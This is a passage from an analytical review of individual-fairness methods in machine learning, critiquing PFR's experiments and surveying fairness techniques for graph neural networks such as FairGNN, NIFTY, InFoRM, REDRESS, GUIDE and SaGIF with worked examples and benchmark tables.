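PFR had the highest AUC on both versions of the data, higher even than with the original data. It also had the highest consistency on the fairness graph, apart from LFR's degenerate run, and nearly equal error rates and acceptance rates across groups. With only 600 judged pairs, it already reached 90% consistency and 95% AUC.

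Fairness methods do not usually improve on the original data. Lahoti and colleagues explain that the edges help PFR bring together deserving applicants from groups whose scores have different distributions. But the edges may also contain information about the labels. The paper does not specify what the two regressions were trained to predict, but it was probably the label itself, whether an applicant can finish. If so, the edges come from models fitted to the true outcomes, which a human expert would not have. An edge would then mean that two applicants have similar chances of a positive label, and PFR would look for directions in which such applicants are alike. Consistency on the fairness graph and AUC would measure nearly the same thing, so PFR's success on both should not be counted as two separate pieces of evidence.

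PFR may have had another advantage, unrelated to judgements. A linear model given both scores and the group could classify every applicant correctly, because the labels depend only on the total score and a cut-off that differs by group. Lahoti and colleagues removed the group from the original data. Without it, a single cut-off of 0.5 on the total score would classify about 88% of applicants correctly, assuming that both scores have a standard deviation of 1.

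PFR seems to have kept group membership as an input. Lahoti and colleagues list it among the three features of the smaller dataset, and they plot PFR's representation with two coordinates. If PFR had received only the two scores, its constraint would have allowed it only to rotate or reflect the data, leaving the groups as far apart as before, but the plot shows them well mixed. Comparing PFR with a logistic regression that also received group membership would show how much of PFR's lead came from the edges.

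### Neighbourhoods rated by residents

The second test was to predict whether a US community is violent, using data on income, demographics and policing. The protected group was communities without a white majority. Lahoti and colleagues collected one-to-five-star ratings of crime and safety that current and past residents had left on the website Niche. They averaged the ratings for each of about 1,500 communities and used the averages to build an equivalence-class graph.

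PFR was the only method that raised consistency on this graph above the level of the original data, but it lost some AUC and some consistency between communities with similar records. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as a tension between the residents' opinions and the data, and let the designer decide which should have priority.

That decision depends on which source is wrong. Lahoti and colleagues warn that residents tend to think well of their own area's safety, which could bias the graph in favour of African-American neighbourhoods. If residents give a violent area four stars, an edge linking it to a peaceful four-star area leads PFR to ignore real violence. But if the official figures exaggerate crime in heavily policed areas, the same edge corrects an error. The experiment had no independent measure of violence that could distinguish these cases.

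On this dataset, PFR's consistency on the fairness graph fell from 68% with all the training labels to 59% with a tenth of them, while AUC changed little. An edge needs a label at both ends, so a tenth of the labels gives only about a hundredth of the edges. PFR therefore kept much of its performance with very little information. But a model that called half the communities violent at random would score 50% on consistency, so PFR's gain over chance halved, from 18 points to 9.

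### Defendants linked by risk scores

The third test used COMPAS records to predict re-arrest, comparing African-American defendants with all others. To build a between-group quantile graph, Lahoti and colleagues ranked defendants within each group by COMPAS decile score, a risk score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe calculates from criminal history and interviews.

They justify this choice by saying that the deciles are within-group scores and are not meant for comparisons across groups. But the deciles are not computed within racial groups. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a decile gives a person's rank within one of eight norm groups, defined by gender and setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or a composite of these). The default is the composite for the person's gender. A Black man and a white man with the default norm group are therefore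 ranked against the same population, and a decile of 7 means the same rank for both.

This mistake does not invalidate the graph, because Lahoti and colleagues re-ranked the deciles within each racial group. But the claim that the scores were already designed that way is wrong. The researchers themselves chose to treat a Black defendant and a white defendant of equal rank as equally deserving, and that choice rests on the anti-subordination assumption. The re-ranking also mixes men and women, although their deciles are ranks in different populations, so a woman and a man who both have a 7 may have quite different raw scores.

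Here PFR performed only about as well as the other representation methods on AUC and on consistency with the fairness graph. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which describes PFR as consistently best on individual fairness by a substantial margin. Its clear advantage was in group fairness, with error rates and rates of positive predictions nearly equal across groups. The similar rates of positive predictions are expected, since a quantile graph favours parity by design.

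### Giving the judgements more weight

Lahoti and colleagues also varied γ, the weight on the fairness graph, while keeping the other settings at their best values. Consistency on the fairness graph rose with γ on all the datasets they tested. They measured consistency on people who were not used to build the training graph, so what PFR learned carried over to new cases.

The effect on AUC depended on whether the edges agreed with the recorded outcomes. On the artificial data, where they did, AUC rose for both groups. On the two real datasets, overall AUC fell by a few percentage points. It fell slightly for the unprotected group but rose for the protected group, so the model became better at ranking protected cases by their recorded outcomes. This is some of the best evidence in PFR's favour, because a model cannot rank people more accurately just by giving them similar predictions. For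 the defendants, though, part of the gain may come from ordinary predictive information, because the edges were based on a score designed to predict re-arrest.

### Equal errors and equal positive rates

Lahoti and colleagues report that PFR achieved near-equal error rates and near-equal rates of positive predictions on all three datasets. As in the admissions example, these goals conflict when base rates differ. If error rates are equal across groups, the gap in positive prediction rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. TPR − FPR measures how informative the model is, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. In the neighbourhood data, the base rates are 0.86 for protected communities and 0.35 for the rest, a gap of 0.51. If a model flags 80% of the violent communities and 20% of the others in both groups, it flags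 71.6% of the protected communities and 41% of the rest, a gap of 31 percentage points.

The claim is only that the rates were nearly equal, so it helps to know how much slack that gives. Let e be the larger of the two gaps in TPR and FPR, and let g be the gap in positive rates. A group's positive rate is a weighted average of its TPR and FPR, so changing both by at most e changes the positive rate by at most e. It follows that

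e + g ≥ 0.51 × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR and FPR can be those of either group. The table shows how informative a model can be if e and g both stay within a given limit.

| Limit on both gaps | Largest TPR − FPR | For example, the model flags about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% of violent areas and 50% of others |
| 5 points | 0.20 | 60% of violent areas and 40% of others |
| 10 points | 0.39 | 70% of violent areas and 31% of others |
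| 15 points | 0.59 | 80% of violent areas and 21% of others |

On the neighbourhood data, then, either PFR's yes-or-no predictions were weak or "near-equal" describes rates that differ by ten points or more. Lahoti and colleagues plot the rates as bars and do not state them in the text. A good AUC is consistent with either explanation, because AUC measures how well the model ranks communities, while error rates depend on the cutoff for a yes. Exact parity would require even more error, since under Zhao and Gordon's bound the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 51%.

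The claim is much easier to believe for the other datasets. The gap in base rates is 0.14 for the defendants, so a model with a TPR − FPR of 0.3 could have e and g of about two points each. For the artificial applicants the gap is only 0.03, so even an excellent model could come close to equality on both measures.

### Independent re-tests

Apart from tests on networks, the only independent re-test of PFR that seems to have appeared by late 2026 is in *iFlipper*. Its inventors compared their label-changing method with LFR, iFair and PFR on COMPAS, Adult and a credit dataset. They tried 15 combinations of settings for PFR. For Adult, they also tuned every method to about the same consistency and compared accuracy. These are the results when similar people are those among each other's 20 nearest neighbours:

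| Method | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFR | 81.5% | 82.7% | 80.6% |
| iFair | 79.7% | 82.0% | 80.5% |
| PFR | 82.6% | 80.8% | 84.4% |
| iFlipper | 84.4% | 85.1% | 84.8% |

PFR was more accurate than LFR and iFair with two of the three models but less accurate than both with the random forest. This inconsistency matters to a data owner, who cannot control which model a department will train. PFR was the fastest, taking 0.41 seconds on COMPAS, compared with 5.7 seconds for iFlipper, 13 minutes for LFR and more than eight hours for iFair.

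iFlipper had better accuracy results, but it needs the labels for a particular task, while PFR can produce a representation without information about what departments will predict. More importantly, PFR was designed to use judgements from outside the data, and this test built the similarity graph from distances between files instead. The test therefore examined PFR's algebra but not the value of those judgements.

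Recent comparisons have tended to use other methods. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, published in October 2026, cites PFR but uses iFlipper and a Laplacian penalty among its baselines instead. On the Adult dataset, it measured the share of people whose predicted probability differed by more than 0.005 from a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. This share was 55% to 56% with iFlipper and 18% with the Laplacian penalty, whose balanced accuracy was one to two percentage points lower. The measure disadvantages iFlipper, which tries to make yes-or-no labels agree, but the result suggests that penalising differences during training is a serious alternative. Nobody appears to have compared such a penalty with PFR on tabular data using people's judgements about who is equally deserving.

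## Why networks undermine fair representations

LFR, iFair and PFR all compute an applicant's representation from that applicant's file alone. Many datasets also record a network of ties between people, such as friendships or joint publications. These ties show that two people know or work with each other, whereas the edges of a fairness graph show that someone has judged them equally deserving. Two applicants may be friends despite differing greatly in merit, or may be equally deserving without ever having met.

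A department that has both the representations and the network can use the ties to improve its predictions. But the ties can also reveal a group membership that the encoder had hidden, and they can separate people whom PFR had placed close together.

### How a graph neural network averages

The usual model for such data is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes each node's representation by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Let h_v be person v's current representation, which at the start is just a list of features. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, write each layer of a GNN as two steps:

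a_v = AGGREGATE({h_u : u is a neighbour of v}),

new h_v = COMBINE(h_v, a_v).

In the simplest version, the new value is the average of the person's value and their neighbours' values. If someone has a value of 1 and their two neighbours have values of 0 and 0.5, their new value is 0.5. A second layer repeats the step, so neighbours of neighbours count too. A graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most common kinds of graph neural network, also weights people by how many neighbours they have and applies learned weights and a nonlinear function. A simpler version, SGC, leaves out the nonlinear function.

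Averaging over friends helps prediction because people tend to resemble their friends. Dai and Wang predicted the working field of users of Pokec, a Slovak social network, with 65.3% accuracy from profiles alone and 70.2% with a GCN. But with averaging, the guarantee provided by a representation independent of the group no longer holds. It covers only decisions based on that representation alone, and a GNN also uses the ties between people, which the data owner's encoder did not alter.

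### Ties reveal the group

Homophily is the tendency to connect with people who share one's characteristics. In Dai and Wang's larger sample from Pokec, where region was the protected attribute, 842,961 of 882,765 ties (95%) joined people from the same region. If ties were random, about 54% would have done so, given the sizes of the groups. This is an extreme case because friendship depends heavily on where people live. Among basketball players on Twitter, grouped as US or overseas, 73% of ties joined players from the same group, compared with 61% if ties were random.

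A small network shows how this can undo an encoder's work. Ana, Ben and Cem belong to the protected group and are all friends with each other. Dina and Emil are outside the group. Cem knows Dina, and Dina knows Emil. The encoder has reduced each person's file to a 0 or a 1, and both values occur in both groups.

| Person | Group | Friends | Encoded value | After one averaging step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
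| Ana | Protected | Ben, Cem | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ben | Protected | Ana, Cem | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cem | Protected | Ana, Ben, Dina | 0 | 0.75 |
| Dina | Other | Cem, Emil | 1 | 0.33 |
| Emil | Other | Dina | 0 | 0.50 |

A department that accepted everyone with a 1 would take two of the three protected applicants and one of the two others, a parity gap of 17 percentage points. After averaging, a department with a cut-off of 0.6 would take all three protected applicants and neither of the others, a gap of 100 points.

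The separation depends on these values. If Dina and Emil swapped theirs, Cem and Emil would both end up at 0.5, and no cut-off would separate the groups. But the ties reveal group membership even without features. Suppose the department knows only that Ana is protected and Emil is not. It assigns 1 to Ana, 0 to Emil and 0.5 to everyone else, then averages once. Ben gets 0.67, Cem 0.63 and Dina 0.33, so the department guesses all three correctly.

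Dai and Wang used a GCN to predict region in a set of 67,797 Pokec users, of whom only 200 had a known region. The GCN's AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a neural network that used only the profiles.

Averaging can also amplify a faint trace of the group that the encoder has left in the features. Let Δ be the difference between the groups' average values, and let a share h of the people in each average belong to the person's own group. After one step the difference is (2h − 1)Δ, which is smaller than before. But averaging over n people also divides the random variation between individuals by √n, if friends' values vary independently. Measured in standard deviations, the distance between the groups therefore changes by a factor of

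(2h − 1)√n.

With h = 0.95 and n = 25, this factor is 4.5. Groups that start 0.2 standard deviations apart end up 0.9 apart. If the values are normally distributed, the largest possible parity gap rises from 8 to 35 percentage points.

*FMP* (2022) proves that averaging accumulates bias when ties are strongly concentrated within groups. *BeMap* (2023) states more broadly that averaging amplifies bias whenever a node's neighbours are unbalanced between groups. But a slight imbalance is not enough by the measure above, since with n = 25 the separation grows only if h exceeds 0.6. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022) found that averaging can make a seemingly innocuous feature correlate with the protected attribute.

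*Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that because averaging is linear, a feature's correlation with the group is equivalent before and after averaging, so any method that reduces the correlation beforehand also works afterwards. The five friends are a counterexample. If we change Ben's value to 0.5, both groups average 0.5 and the correlation is zero, but after one averaging step the groups average 0.54 and 0.42. Averaging is linear, but it mixes different people's values, and the initial correlation does not determine the result. The argument does hold for deleting a feature, since an average of zeros is zero.

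### Filters, adversaries and flipped attributes

Early attempts to hide the group in a network adapted the adversary that Edwards and Storkey had used on ordinary data. In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) trained a filter for each protected attribute, a small neural network that removes information about that attribute from a node's representation. Averaging the outputs of several filters hides several attributes, so one user of a film site could ask it to ignore their gender, and another both gender and age.

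The film data contained only the ratings that 6,040 users had given, so any information about a user in the representations came from ties between users and films. Without filters, a newly trained classifier predicted gender with an AUC of 0.712. Training with all the filters lowered this to 0.511, close to chance, but raised the error of predicted ratings from 0.865 to 1.01, or about 17%.

The filters did much worse on Freebase, a database of facts. The attributes stayed predictable, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.81, while the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. Bose and Hamilton had built these attributes from the entities' types, which are presumably very relevant to the facts the model had to predict. In ordinary data, unequal base rates cause the same conflict between hiding an attribute and predicting accurately.

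Dai and Wang's method, FairGNN, also addresses the problem that few people disclose their protected attributes. It first trains a GNN to estimate the missing attributes from the network. A second GNN predicts the outcome while an adversary tries to recover the estimated attribute from its representations. A penalty also reduces the covariance between the predictions and the estimated attribute. The table shows accuracy and parity gap.

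| Data | Features only | GCN | FairGNN with a GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec, first sample | 65.3%, 3.8 points | 70.2%, 9.9 points | 70.0%, 0.9 points |
| Pokec, second sample | 63.1%, 3.3 points | 70.5%, 9.6 points | 70.1%, 0.8 points |
| Basketball players | 63.6%, 6.0 points | 71.2%, 7.9 points | 71.1%, 1.0 points |

FairGNN removed most of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Edwards and Storkey's method, which was built for data without network ties, was less effective when network information was included. On the first Pokec sample, it left a gap of 2.8 points when it used profiles alone, but 5.8 points when Dai and Wang added a description of each user's position in the network.

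The theory behind FairGNN is less convincing than these results. Dai and Wang prove that errors in the estimated attributes do no harm if, among people of the same true group, the estimate is independent of the representation. They consider this generally true because the two GNNs share no parameters, but both GNNs use the same social network. A person in the protected group whose friends are mostly outside it is likely to get both a wrong estimate and a representation like those friends', so the two are not independent.

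Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) tried a different method, NIFTY, in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*. NIFTY copies each node, flips the protected attribute in the copy, and trains the GNN to give both similar representations. Their unfairness score is the share of people whose prediction changes when their own protected attribute flips. NIFTY cut this score by 92.01%, averaged over three datasets and five kinds of GNN.

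The flip changes only the person's own attribute, so Ana still has two protected friends after it. A model that rejected anyone whose friends were mostly protected would therefore get a perfect unfairness score of zero. This helps explain why the parity gap did not always follow the score. With a GCN, the gap fell from 41.94 points to 15.08 on German credit data but rose from 10.76 to 12.40 on credit card data. Agarwal and colleagues state that NIFTY does not sacrifice predictive performance, yet with a GCN on bail records the AUC fell from 86.52 to 81.40. All three networks join people with similar records, so the experiments did not involve real social ties.

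### Changing the ties

Since the ties carry the information, several methods alter them. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2022) found in *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* that about 90% of the neighbourhoods in Cora, a network of citations between papers, contained only one group. Their strictest version adds neighbours until every group is equally common around each node. Ana, whose friends are both protected, would gain Dina and Emil as neighbours. A looser version only requires a node's own group to be as common around it as the largest other group. Chen and colleagues report better fairness and, in most cases, better accuracy. *BeMap* instead samples a balanced set of neighbours at each step.

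*Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) goes further and generates a whole new network whose ties are independent of the protected attribute. *FairGSE* (2025) learns a new set of ties during training and aims to avoid the high false positive rates that fairer GNNs can have. These methods suit an organisation that trains its own model. They protect less in the application service's case, because a department that has the original friendships can ignore the altered ones.

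*FairProp* (2026) keeps the ties but changes the averaging by adding layers that promote fairness as information spreads. In node classification tests averaged over 20 runs, it was always the fairest method and among the most accurate. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that many existing methods, including those that edit ties or use adversaries, can require more computation and add complexity.

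Comparisons between these methods are fragile. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) found that the kind of GNN and the rule for stopping training significantly affect fairness, as does the fairness method. In one comparison in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026), FairGNN had an average parity gap of 5.2 points with a standard deviation of 5.3, while an ordinary neural network had a gap of 8.5 with a standard deviation of 9.9. Variation this large could easily reverse their order. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) uses a cleaner test by generating artificial networks whose features carry no information about the group, so any bias must come from the ties. It then varies homophily separately for the majority and the minority.

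### Identical representations, different friends

Averaging also interferes with PFR's aim. In the four-applicant example, PFR gave A, who was privileged, and C, who was disadvantaged, the same value of 1 because the judges considered them equally deserving. Now give A two friends with values of 1, and C two friends with values of 0. One averaging step produces

A: (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1,

C: (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33.

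A cut-off of 0.5 now accepts A and rejects C. If C's friends also know each other and nobody else, they get 0.33 too, so C ends up with the same value as two people with weaker academic scores. Averaging makes friends more similar, much as PFR's fairness penalty does for people judged equally deserving, but it does so whether or not anyone considers the friends equally deserving.

The damage grows with the number of neighbours. If two people have the same features and n neighbours each, one step of averaging separates them by n/(n + 1) times the difference between their neighbours' averages. That is two-thirds of the difference with two neighbours each and 96% with 24. A GNN can learn to give a person's own features more weight, but ordinary training will do so only if it improves predictions.

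PFR's objective has no term for ties between nodes, so studies of networks have used it only to preprocess the features for training a GNN. In *Promoting Fairness in GNNs*, Jia and Zhang (2023) explain that they did this because PFR is not designed for network data.

### Measuring fairness by rankings

Jia and Zhang judge fairness by whether a model's outputs preserve the order of similarity between people. If person i is more similar to j than to k, the model's output for i should also be more similar to its output for j than to its output for k. They measure this with NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain). For a given person, the score takes the ten people whose outputs are most similar and adds up their true similarities to that person, dividing each by log₂(rank + 1) so that the first places count most. It divides this total by the highest total that any list of ten could reach,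 so a perfect order scores 1.

Suppose we list the two people most similar to Ana, whose similarity is 0.9 to Ben, 0.5 to Cem and 0.1 to Dina. The best list is Ben then Cem, with a total of 0.9 + 0.5/1.58 = 1.22. If the model's outputs put Dina first and Ben second, the total is 0.1 + 0.9/1.58 = 0.67, and the score is 0.67/1.22 = 0.55. Studies average this score over everyone and usually report it as a percentage. The "true" similarities come from a formula applied to features or ties, not from human judgments.

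Jia and Zhang compared methods on six networks with two kinds of GNN each, measuring similarity first by features and then by ties. PFR lowered NDCG@10 in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except a GCN on Facebook data with similarity based on ties. The smallest drop was from 37.18 to 37.15, on the citation network ACM, and the largest was from 74.00 to 48.40, on a network of computer science co-authors.

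The paper's own method, JacoLip, penalises the GNN when a person's output changes sharply with that person's features. Adding it to an ordinary GNN raised the score in all 24 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that limiting the size of these changes preserves the order of similarities. That does not follow, because halving every output halves the changes but leaves every ranking the same. The penalty also covers only the person's own features, so it does not limit the neighbours' influence, which is what separated A from C.

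### When features and ties disagree

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SaGIF*, looked for the reason that GNNs treat similar people differently. For each node they listed the ten others with the most similar features and the ten with the most similar sets of neighbours. Their measure of agreement, which they call similarity consistency, is the share of names on both lists:

c_v = |features list ∩ ties list| / 10.

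A person whose two lists share two names has an agreement of 0.2. This measure is unrelated to the consistency scores used for LFR and PFR, which compare predictions.

In ACM and two co-author networks, one in computer science and one in physics, most nodes had low agreement between their features and their ties. Nodes with higher agreement had higher NDCG@10, for both GCN and SGC and whether similarity was based on features or ties. Zhu and colleagues conclude that disagreement between features and ties is the source of individual unfairness in GNNs.

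Averaging makes that explanation plausible, as the example of A and C shows. But part of the pattern is almost automatic, because a GNN's output blends features and ties. If both yield the same ten people, the output will probably match that list, but it cannot match both lists if they differ. The finding therefore does not show which list identifies the people who deserve similar treatment.

SaGIF, Zhu and colleagues' method, measures similarity using both node features and the network. It links each node to those with the most similar features, then averages this feature graph with the network. Two nodes count as similar if their rows in the combined matrix are similar. An alternative version converts path lengths in the network into extra features, but they found little difference overall between the two versions.

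The method then joins each node to its most similar nodes and computes eigenvectors of the resulting graph's Laplacian, the kind of matrix that PFR uses. The eigenvectors give every node a short list of numbers, with similar nodes tending to get similar lists. A second GNN processes these lists alongside the main one, and the main GNN receives both. The loss is

L = L_t + αL_s,

where L_t is the ordinary prediction error, L_s penalises lists that no longer match the similarity measure, and α sets the balance. Replacing the starting lists with random ones hurt performance considerably, while changing α from 0.001 to 100 made much less difference. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the GNN the similarity information as an input.

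Zhu and colleagues tested SaGIF on six networks, where the task was to predict a paper's topic or an author's field. Each figure is an average over five runs with a GCN.

| Network | AUC: plain / PFR / SaGIF | NDCG@10: plain / PFR / SaGIF |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 95.62 / 91.25 / 95.89 | 58.57 / 57.27 / 58.88 |
| CiteSeer | 85.07 / 85.34 / 85.87 | 66.00 / 65.74 / 66.32 |
| PubMed | 90.33 / 87.70 / 90.64 | 36.36 / 35.97 / 37.10 |
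| ACM | 92.13 / 92.19 / 92.98 | 33.31 / 33.89 / 34.23 |
| Coauthor-cs | 99.13 / 97.66 / 99.23 | 45.60 / 44.54 / 53.14 |
| Coauthor-phy | 99.56 / 95.45 / 99.58 | 32.45 / 26.50 / 32.28 |

SaGIF improved NDCG@10 on five of the six networks without lowering AUC on any of them. The gain was large only on Coauthor-cs; the other four gains were below one point. On Coauthor-phy, SaGIF scored slightly below the plain GCN, and REDRESS, an earlier method that trains directly on rankings, reached 37.35.

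PFR lowered NDCG@10 on every network except ACM. The drops on CiteSeer and PubMed were about the size of the variation between runs, but on Coauthor-phy NDCG@10 fell by six points and AUC by four. The results were more extreme with SGC, where PFR raised NDCG@10 on CiteSeer from 63.80 to 67.28 but cut it on ACM from 57.15 to 35.36.

### What the comparison asked of PFR

The losses in AUC are reasonable evidence against using PFR this way, since a data owner who prepares features for a GNN wants them to stay useful. On Coauthor-phy with SGC, the AUC fell from 99.30 to 85.42. PFR keeps the directions in which neighbours and linked people differ least, and these may contain the least information about an author's field.

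The fairness scores are much weaker evidence. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, Zhu and colleagues set γ, the weight on the fairness graph, to one millionth. This was too small for the fairness graph to matter, however many pairs it linked. Even if it had linked all 194 million pairs of the 19,717 papers in PubMed, the largest of the three networks, and the data graph had only about 100,000 edges with weights near 1, the fairness graph would have contributed about 0.2% as much weight as the data graph. On these networks, they essentially tested PFR without its fairness graph. On the other three networks, γ was 0.01, which could matter, but the paper does not specify which pairs the fairness graph linked.

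Zhu and colleagues computed the true similarities from the original features, so NDCG@10 also gave the best score to a model that preserved those similarities. PFR is instead meant to override the features when judges know better. In the hiring example, the recruiter considers Aisha and Elif equally deserving, although one has 9,000 citations and the other 1,200. A representation that followed her judgement and placed them together would score lower. Because the similarities came from features the model already had, PFR had no outside knowledge to use in this comparison.

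The tasks also did not involve deciding what anyone deserves. The nodes in four of the six networks are papers, and predicting a paper's topic treats nobody unfairly. A better test of PFR would use a network of people, edges from judges who had information missing from the files, and a score based on the pairs those judges had linked. It could also fit PFR to the features after the averaging step, so that the fairness penalty covered differences introduced by a person's friends.

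## Building similarity constraints into network models

Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR) changes people's data before a graph neural network averages each person's data with that of their neighbours, so the averaging can separate people whom PFR had placed together. Other methods avoid this by applying the similarity constraint to the model's outputs, after the averaging. Most of these methods require a known similarity for every pair of people, whereas PFR needs judgements on only some pairs.

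### A penalty on the outputs

Kang, He and colleagues (2020), in *InFoRM*, start from a table S of similarities, in which S_ij is high if nodes i and j are alike. If y_i is the model's output for node i, their fairness condition is

‖y_i − y_j‖² ≤ ε / S_ij for every pair i, j.

With ε = 0.1, the outputs for two people with a similarity of 0.8 may have a squared distance of up to 0.125, while a similarity of 0.1 allows a squared distance of up to 1. If similarities run from 0 to 1, even identical people may have outputs with a squared distance of up to ε, whereas Dwork and colleagues' condition would require identical treatment.

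Kang and colleagues thought that few models could meet this condition for every pair, so they limit a total instead. Multiplying both sides by S_ij and adding up over all pairs gives

Σ_i,j S_ij ‖y_i − y_j‖² = 2 Tr(YᵀL_S Y)

on the left, where the rows of Y are the outputs and L_S is the graph Laplacian of S. They call Tr(YᵀL_S Y) the bias. It has the same form as PFR's fairness penalty, but it applies to the model's outputs instead of to weighted sums of features. Like iFair's loss, it is a total, so a large error for one person can disappear in it.

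In the earlier example, the judges linked A and C. PFR gave both a value of 1, but averaging over their friends moved C to 0.33. PFR's penalty for this pair is zero because PFR computes it before the averaging. InFoRM's penalty is (1 − 0.33)² = 0.44.

An owner can reduce the bias by changing the ties before training, adding the penalty to the model's loss during training, or smoothing the finished outputs with the formula that Petersen and colleagues applied to language models a year later. If the smoothing strength α is 1 and A and C have no other links, their outputs move to 0.78 and 0.56, so a cut-off of 0.5 accepts both.

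Kang and colleagues tested these options on five networks, using formulas to measure similarity. One model, LINE, gives each node a list of numbers that helps predict its ties. Smoothing LINE's output removed 72% to 98% of the bias and changed the AUC for predicting ties by between −0.048 and +0.031. Adding the penalty during training removed 42% to 56% of the bias on three networks but less than 8% on the other two. Changing the ties was by far the slowest option. For PageRank, which scores how central each node is, it took between 9 minutes and just over an hour, while smoothing took less than a tenth of a second.

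They also proved a limit on how much smoothing can change the outputs, but the limit is too loose to be useful. For a network of 18,772 physicists, with α = 0.5 and normalised ties, the limit is at least 137 times the size of the original outputs. Smoothing can never change the outputs by more than their own size, because it only shrinks differences.

### Matching rankings instead of distances

A year later, Dong, Kang and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks*, objected to limits on distance. Similarities and outputs have different units, so the constant that relates them is hard to choose. They also argued that absolute distances can mislead. Suppose the model puts Ana 30 from Cem and Ben 20 from Cem, and the limit for both pairs is 25. Only Ana and Cem exceed the limit, even though Cem is the closest person to Ana and most people are closer to Ben than Cem is. This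 is a flaw only if fairness depends on how a pair compares with other pairs.

Their method, REDRESS, requires only that the outputs preserve the order of the similarities in S, the standard by which Jia and Zhang later judged PFR. Sorting people by similarity is not differentiable, so ordinary training cannot optimise this order directly. REDRESS instead takes a person i and two others, j and m, and turns the similarities of their outputs, ŝ, into a probability that j is closer to i than m is:

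P̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(ŝ_ij − ŝ_im))).

The target is 1 if j is closer under S, 0 if m is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. Suppose Ben should be closer to Ana than Cem is, but the output similarities to Ana are 0.5 for Ben and 0.7 for Cem. With α = 1, P̂ is 0.45 and the logarithmic loss is 0.80. Swapping the two similarities would reduce the loss to 0.60. The training objective adds these losses, multiplied by a constant γ, to the ordinary prediction error.

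Comparing every pair of other people for each of 1,000 people would take 498.5 million comparisons. REDRESS therefore weights each comparison by its effect on NDCG@k, which focuses training on the top k places. It still takes a lot of computation, and its original version trains on the whole network at once. In *Analyzing the Effect of Sampling in GNNs on Individual Fairness*, Salganik, Diaz and Farnadi (2022) adapted it to GraphSAGE, a GNN that trains on samples of each node's neighbours. On two datasets, they found similar accuracy and better individual fairness than with a GCN.

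Rankings avoid the problem of units, but they do not limit how differently a model may treat two similar people. Suppose Ana and Ben are nearly identical, Cem is very different from both, and Cem is slightly closer to Ben than to Ana. Scores of 0 for Ana, 0.4 for Ben and 1 for Cem preserve, for each person, the ranking of the other two by similarity, but a cut-off of 0.3 accepts Ben and rejects Ana.

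### Equal protection for each group

Similar people may get consistent treatment in one group and erratic treatment in another. Song, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *GUIDE*, set out to make the level of individual fairness similar across groups. The usual measure of this is GDIF (group disparity of individual fairness). For two groups with biases B₁ and B₂, it is

max(B₁/B₂, B₂/B₁),

which equals 1 if the groups are equal. With more groups, the measure adds up this ratio over all pairs of groups.

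If the bias is 0.2 in one group and 0.1 in the other, the ratio is 2. A model could reduce the ratio to 1 by treating the second group as inconsistently as the first, which would benefit neither group. GUIDE's objective discourages this because it combines several fairness aims. Unlike InFoRM and REDRESS, GUIDE requires each person's group membership.

### Each method wins on its own measure

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE on seven networks. For a network of 67,796 Pokec users, it reports a total difference and a group ratio. The total difference is a version of InFoRM's bias measure that uses distances instead of squared distances, and the group ratio is GDIF, apparently multiplied by 100.

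| Method | AUC (higher is better) | Total difference (lower is better) | NDCG@10 (higher is better) | Group ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 66.50 | 2,500,000 | 44.56 | 111.92 |
| InFoRM | 60.53 | 910 | 48.78 | 118.07 |
| REDRESS | 62.31 | 200,000 | 54.30 | 167.56 |
| GUIDE | 63.55 | 1,800 | 49.02 | 108.75 |

The pattern was the same on the other networks. InFoRM always had the lowest total difference, REDRESS had the highest NDCG@10 on all five networks where it ran, and GUIDE had the lowest group ratio on all six where it ran. One would expect this if each method optimises its own definition of fairness, so a data owner has to choose a definition before using the benchmark to help choose a method.

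A method could also improve one measure while worsening another. On a second Pokec network, REDRESS raised NDCG@10 from 37.01 to 48.53, but its total difference was about 35 times that of the plain GNN. On a network of credit card clients, InFoRM cut the total difference by a factor of 250, but NDCG@10 fell from 39.01 to 37.11. Dong and colleagues recommend GUIDE to owners who want a general improvement, because it was often second best on the measures it was not designed for.

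Memory also limited the choice of method. REDRESS ran out of memory on both networks of researchers, which have 39,424 and 129,726 nodes, and GUIDE ran out on the larger one. InFoRM ran on all the networks. Node count only partly explains this, because REDRESS handled the 67,796 Pokec users, more than the number of nodes in the smaller researcher network. Each Pokec user has 276 features, while each researcher has 5,694.

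None of these comparisons used human judgements about who deserves similar treatment. In *Individual Fairness in Graphs Using Local and Global Structural Information*, Sium, Li and Varshney also object that earlier work considered only node features. They argue that ignoring a person's position in the network can leave representations biased against unprivileged people.

### A hint learned from the fairness graph

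*GFairHint* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) accepts either similarities computed by a formula or yes-or-no judgements like PFR's. It trains one GNN on the fairness graph to predict which nodes share an edge. This GNN produces a vector v_i for each person i, called the person's fairness hint, and the predicted probability of an edge between i and j is σ(v_i · v_j), where σ is the logistic function. A second GNN processes the ordinary network, and a small neural network makes the final prediction from the second GNN's output and the hint. The hints can be reused with a different second GNN.

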